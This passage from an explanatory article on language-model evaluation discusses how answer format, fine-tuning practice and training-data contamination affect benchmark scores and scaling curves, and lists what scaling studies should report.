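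Changing the format of other tests gave the best evidence that practice, not recall, explained the newer models' lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability. The newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the answers as multiple-choice options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points.

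They also ran the comparison in reverse, removing the answer options from MMLU, and the newer models' lead shrank to under a point. This is weaker evidence against recall, because the Hubble models often recalled an item only in the format they had seen. The newer models could have memorised MMLU questions without benefiting once the format changed.

Practice also changed the shape of the scaling curve. Before fine-tuning, the older models scored close to chance on MMLU up to about the size of Pythia 6.9B and then improved quickly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began improving at about the size of Pythia 410M. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after it. Much of what looked like a sudden new ability was therefore models becoming large enough to learn to handle multiple-choice questions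 without extra practice.

Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model, all trained on the Pile, scored at about chance on MMLU and GSM8K, while Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instructions and answers, did much better. After the same fine-tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed similar curves. An experimenter who compared the Pile with a newer corpus by testing the models only before fine-tuning might conclude that the Pile teaches little that transfers to these tests.

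Fine-tuning every model on the same task examples is a good remedy for unequal prior training on the task, but it doesn't remove contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that fine-tuning on clean examples could even restore an advantage from leaked test items. Scores after fine-tuning also no longer measure zero-shot transfer, so a study of zero-shot transfer needs to report the scores from before fine-tuning as well, and to search for overlap separately.

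### What a scaling study should report

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that larger datasets would require extra care to account for overlap, both in loss and in scores on tasks. For a study that uses public web data, four things would let readers judge how much overlap affects the result:

- The exact version of the corpus, including any deduplication or deliberate repeats, and how many tokens and passes each model trained on.
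- The overlap for each model size. If larger models trained on more text, a single figure for the whole study can't describe them all. The study should also give each model's loss on matching and non-matching tokens separately. If the loss on matching tokens falls much faster as models grow, the slope is probably biased.
- A second fit that leaves out the overlapping items. The study should remove the same items for every model, even if only the largest model's corpus contained them, because otherwise the test changes along the curve. Harder items may improve at a different rate as models grow, so it helps to compare the result with a fit that leaves out an equal number of clean items of similar difficulty.
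- A fit on text written after the corpus was complete, matched as closely as possible in subject and format. A similar exponent on new text suggests that recall isn't driving the slope. A smaller exponent could mean recall, but it could also mean that the new text is harder to learn.

Both refits need error ranges for the exponents and for *E*. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in random seed. The clean gain from scale was 0.20 in the example at the start of this section, so a 0.02 difference in a single pair of runs could noticeably change the slope.

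Studies that report accuracy should also give the sampling temperature and the version of the scoring software. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in EleutherAI's widely used evaluation program that made it reject about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions. The developers fixed it in August 2025, so a curve that combines scores from before and after the fix could show an improvement due only to the software.
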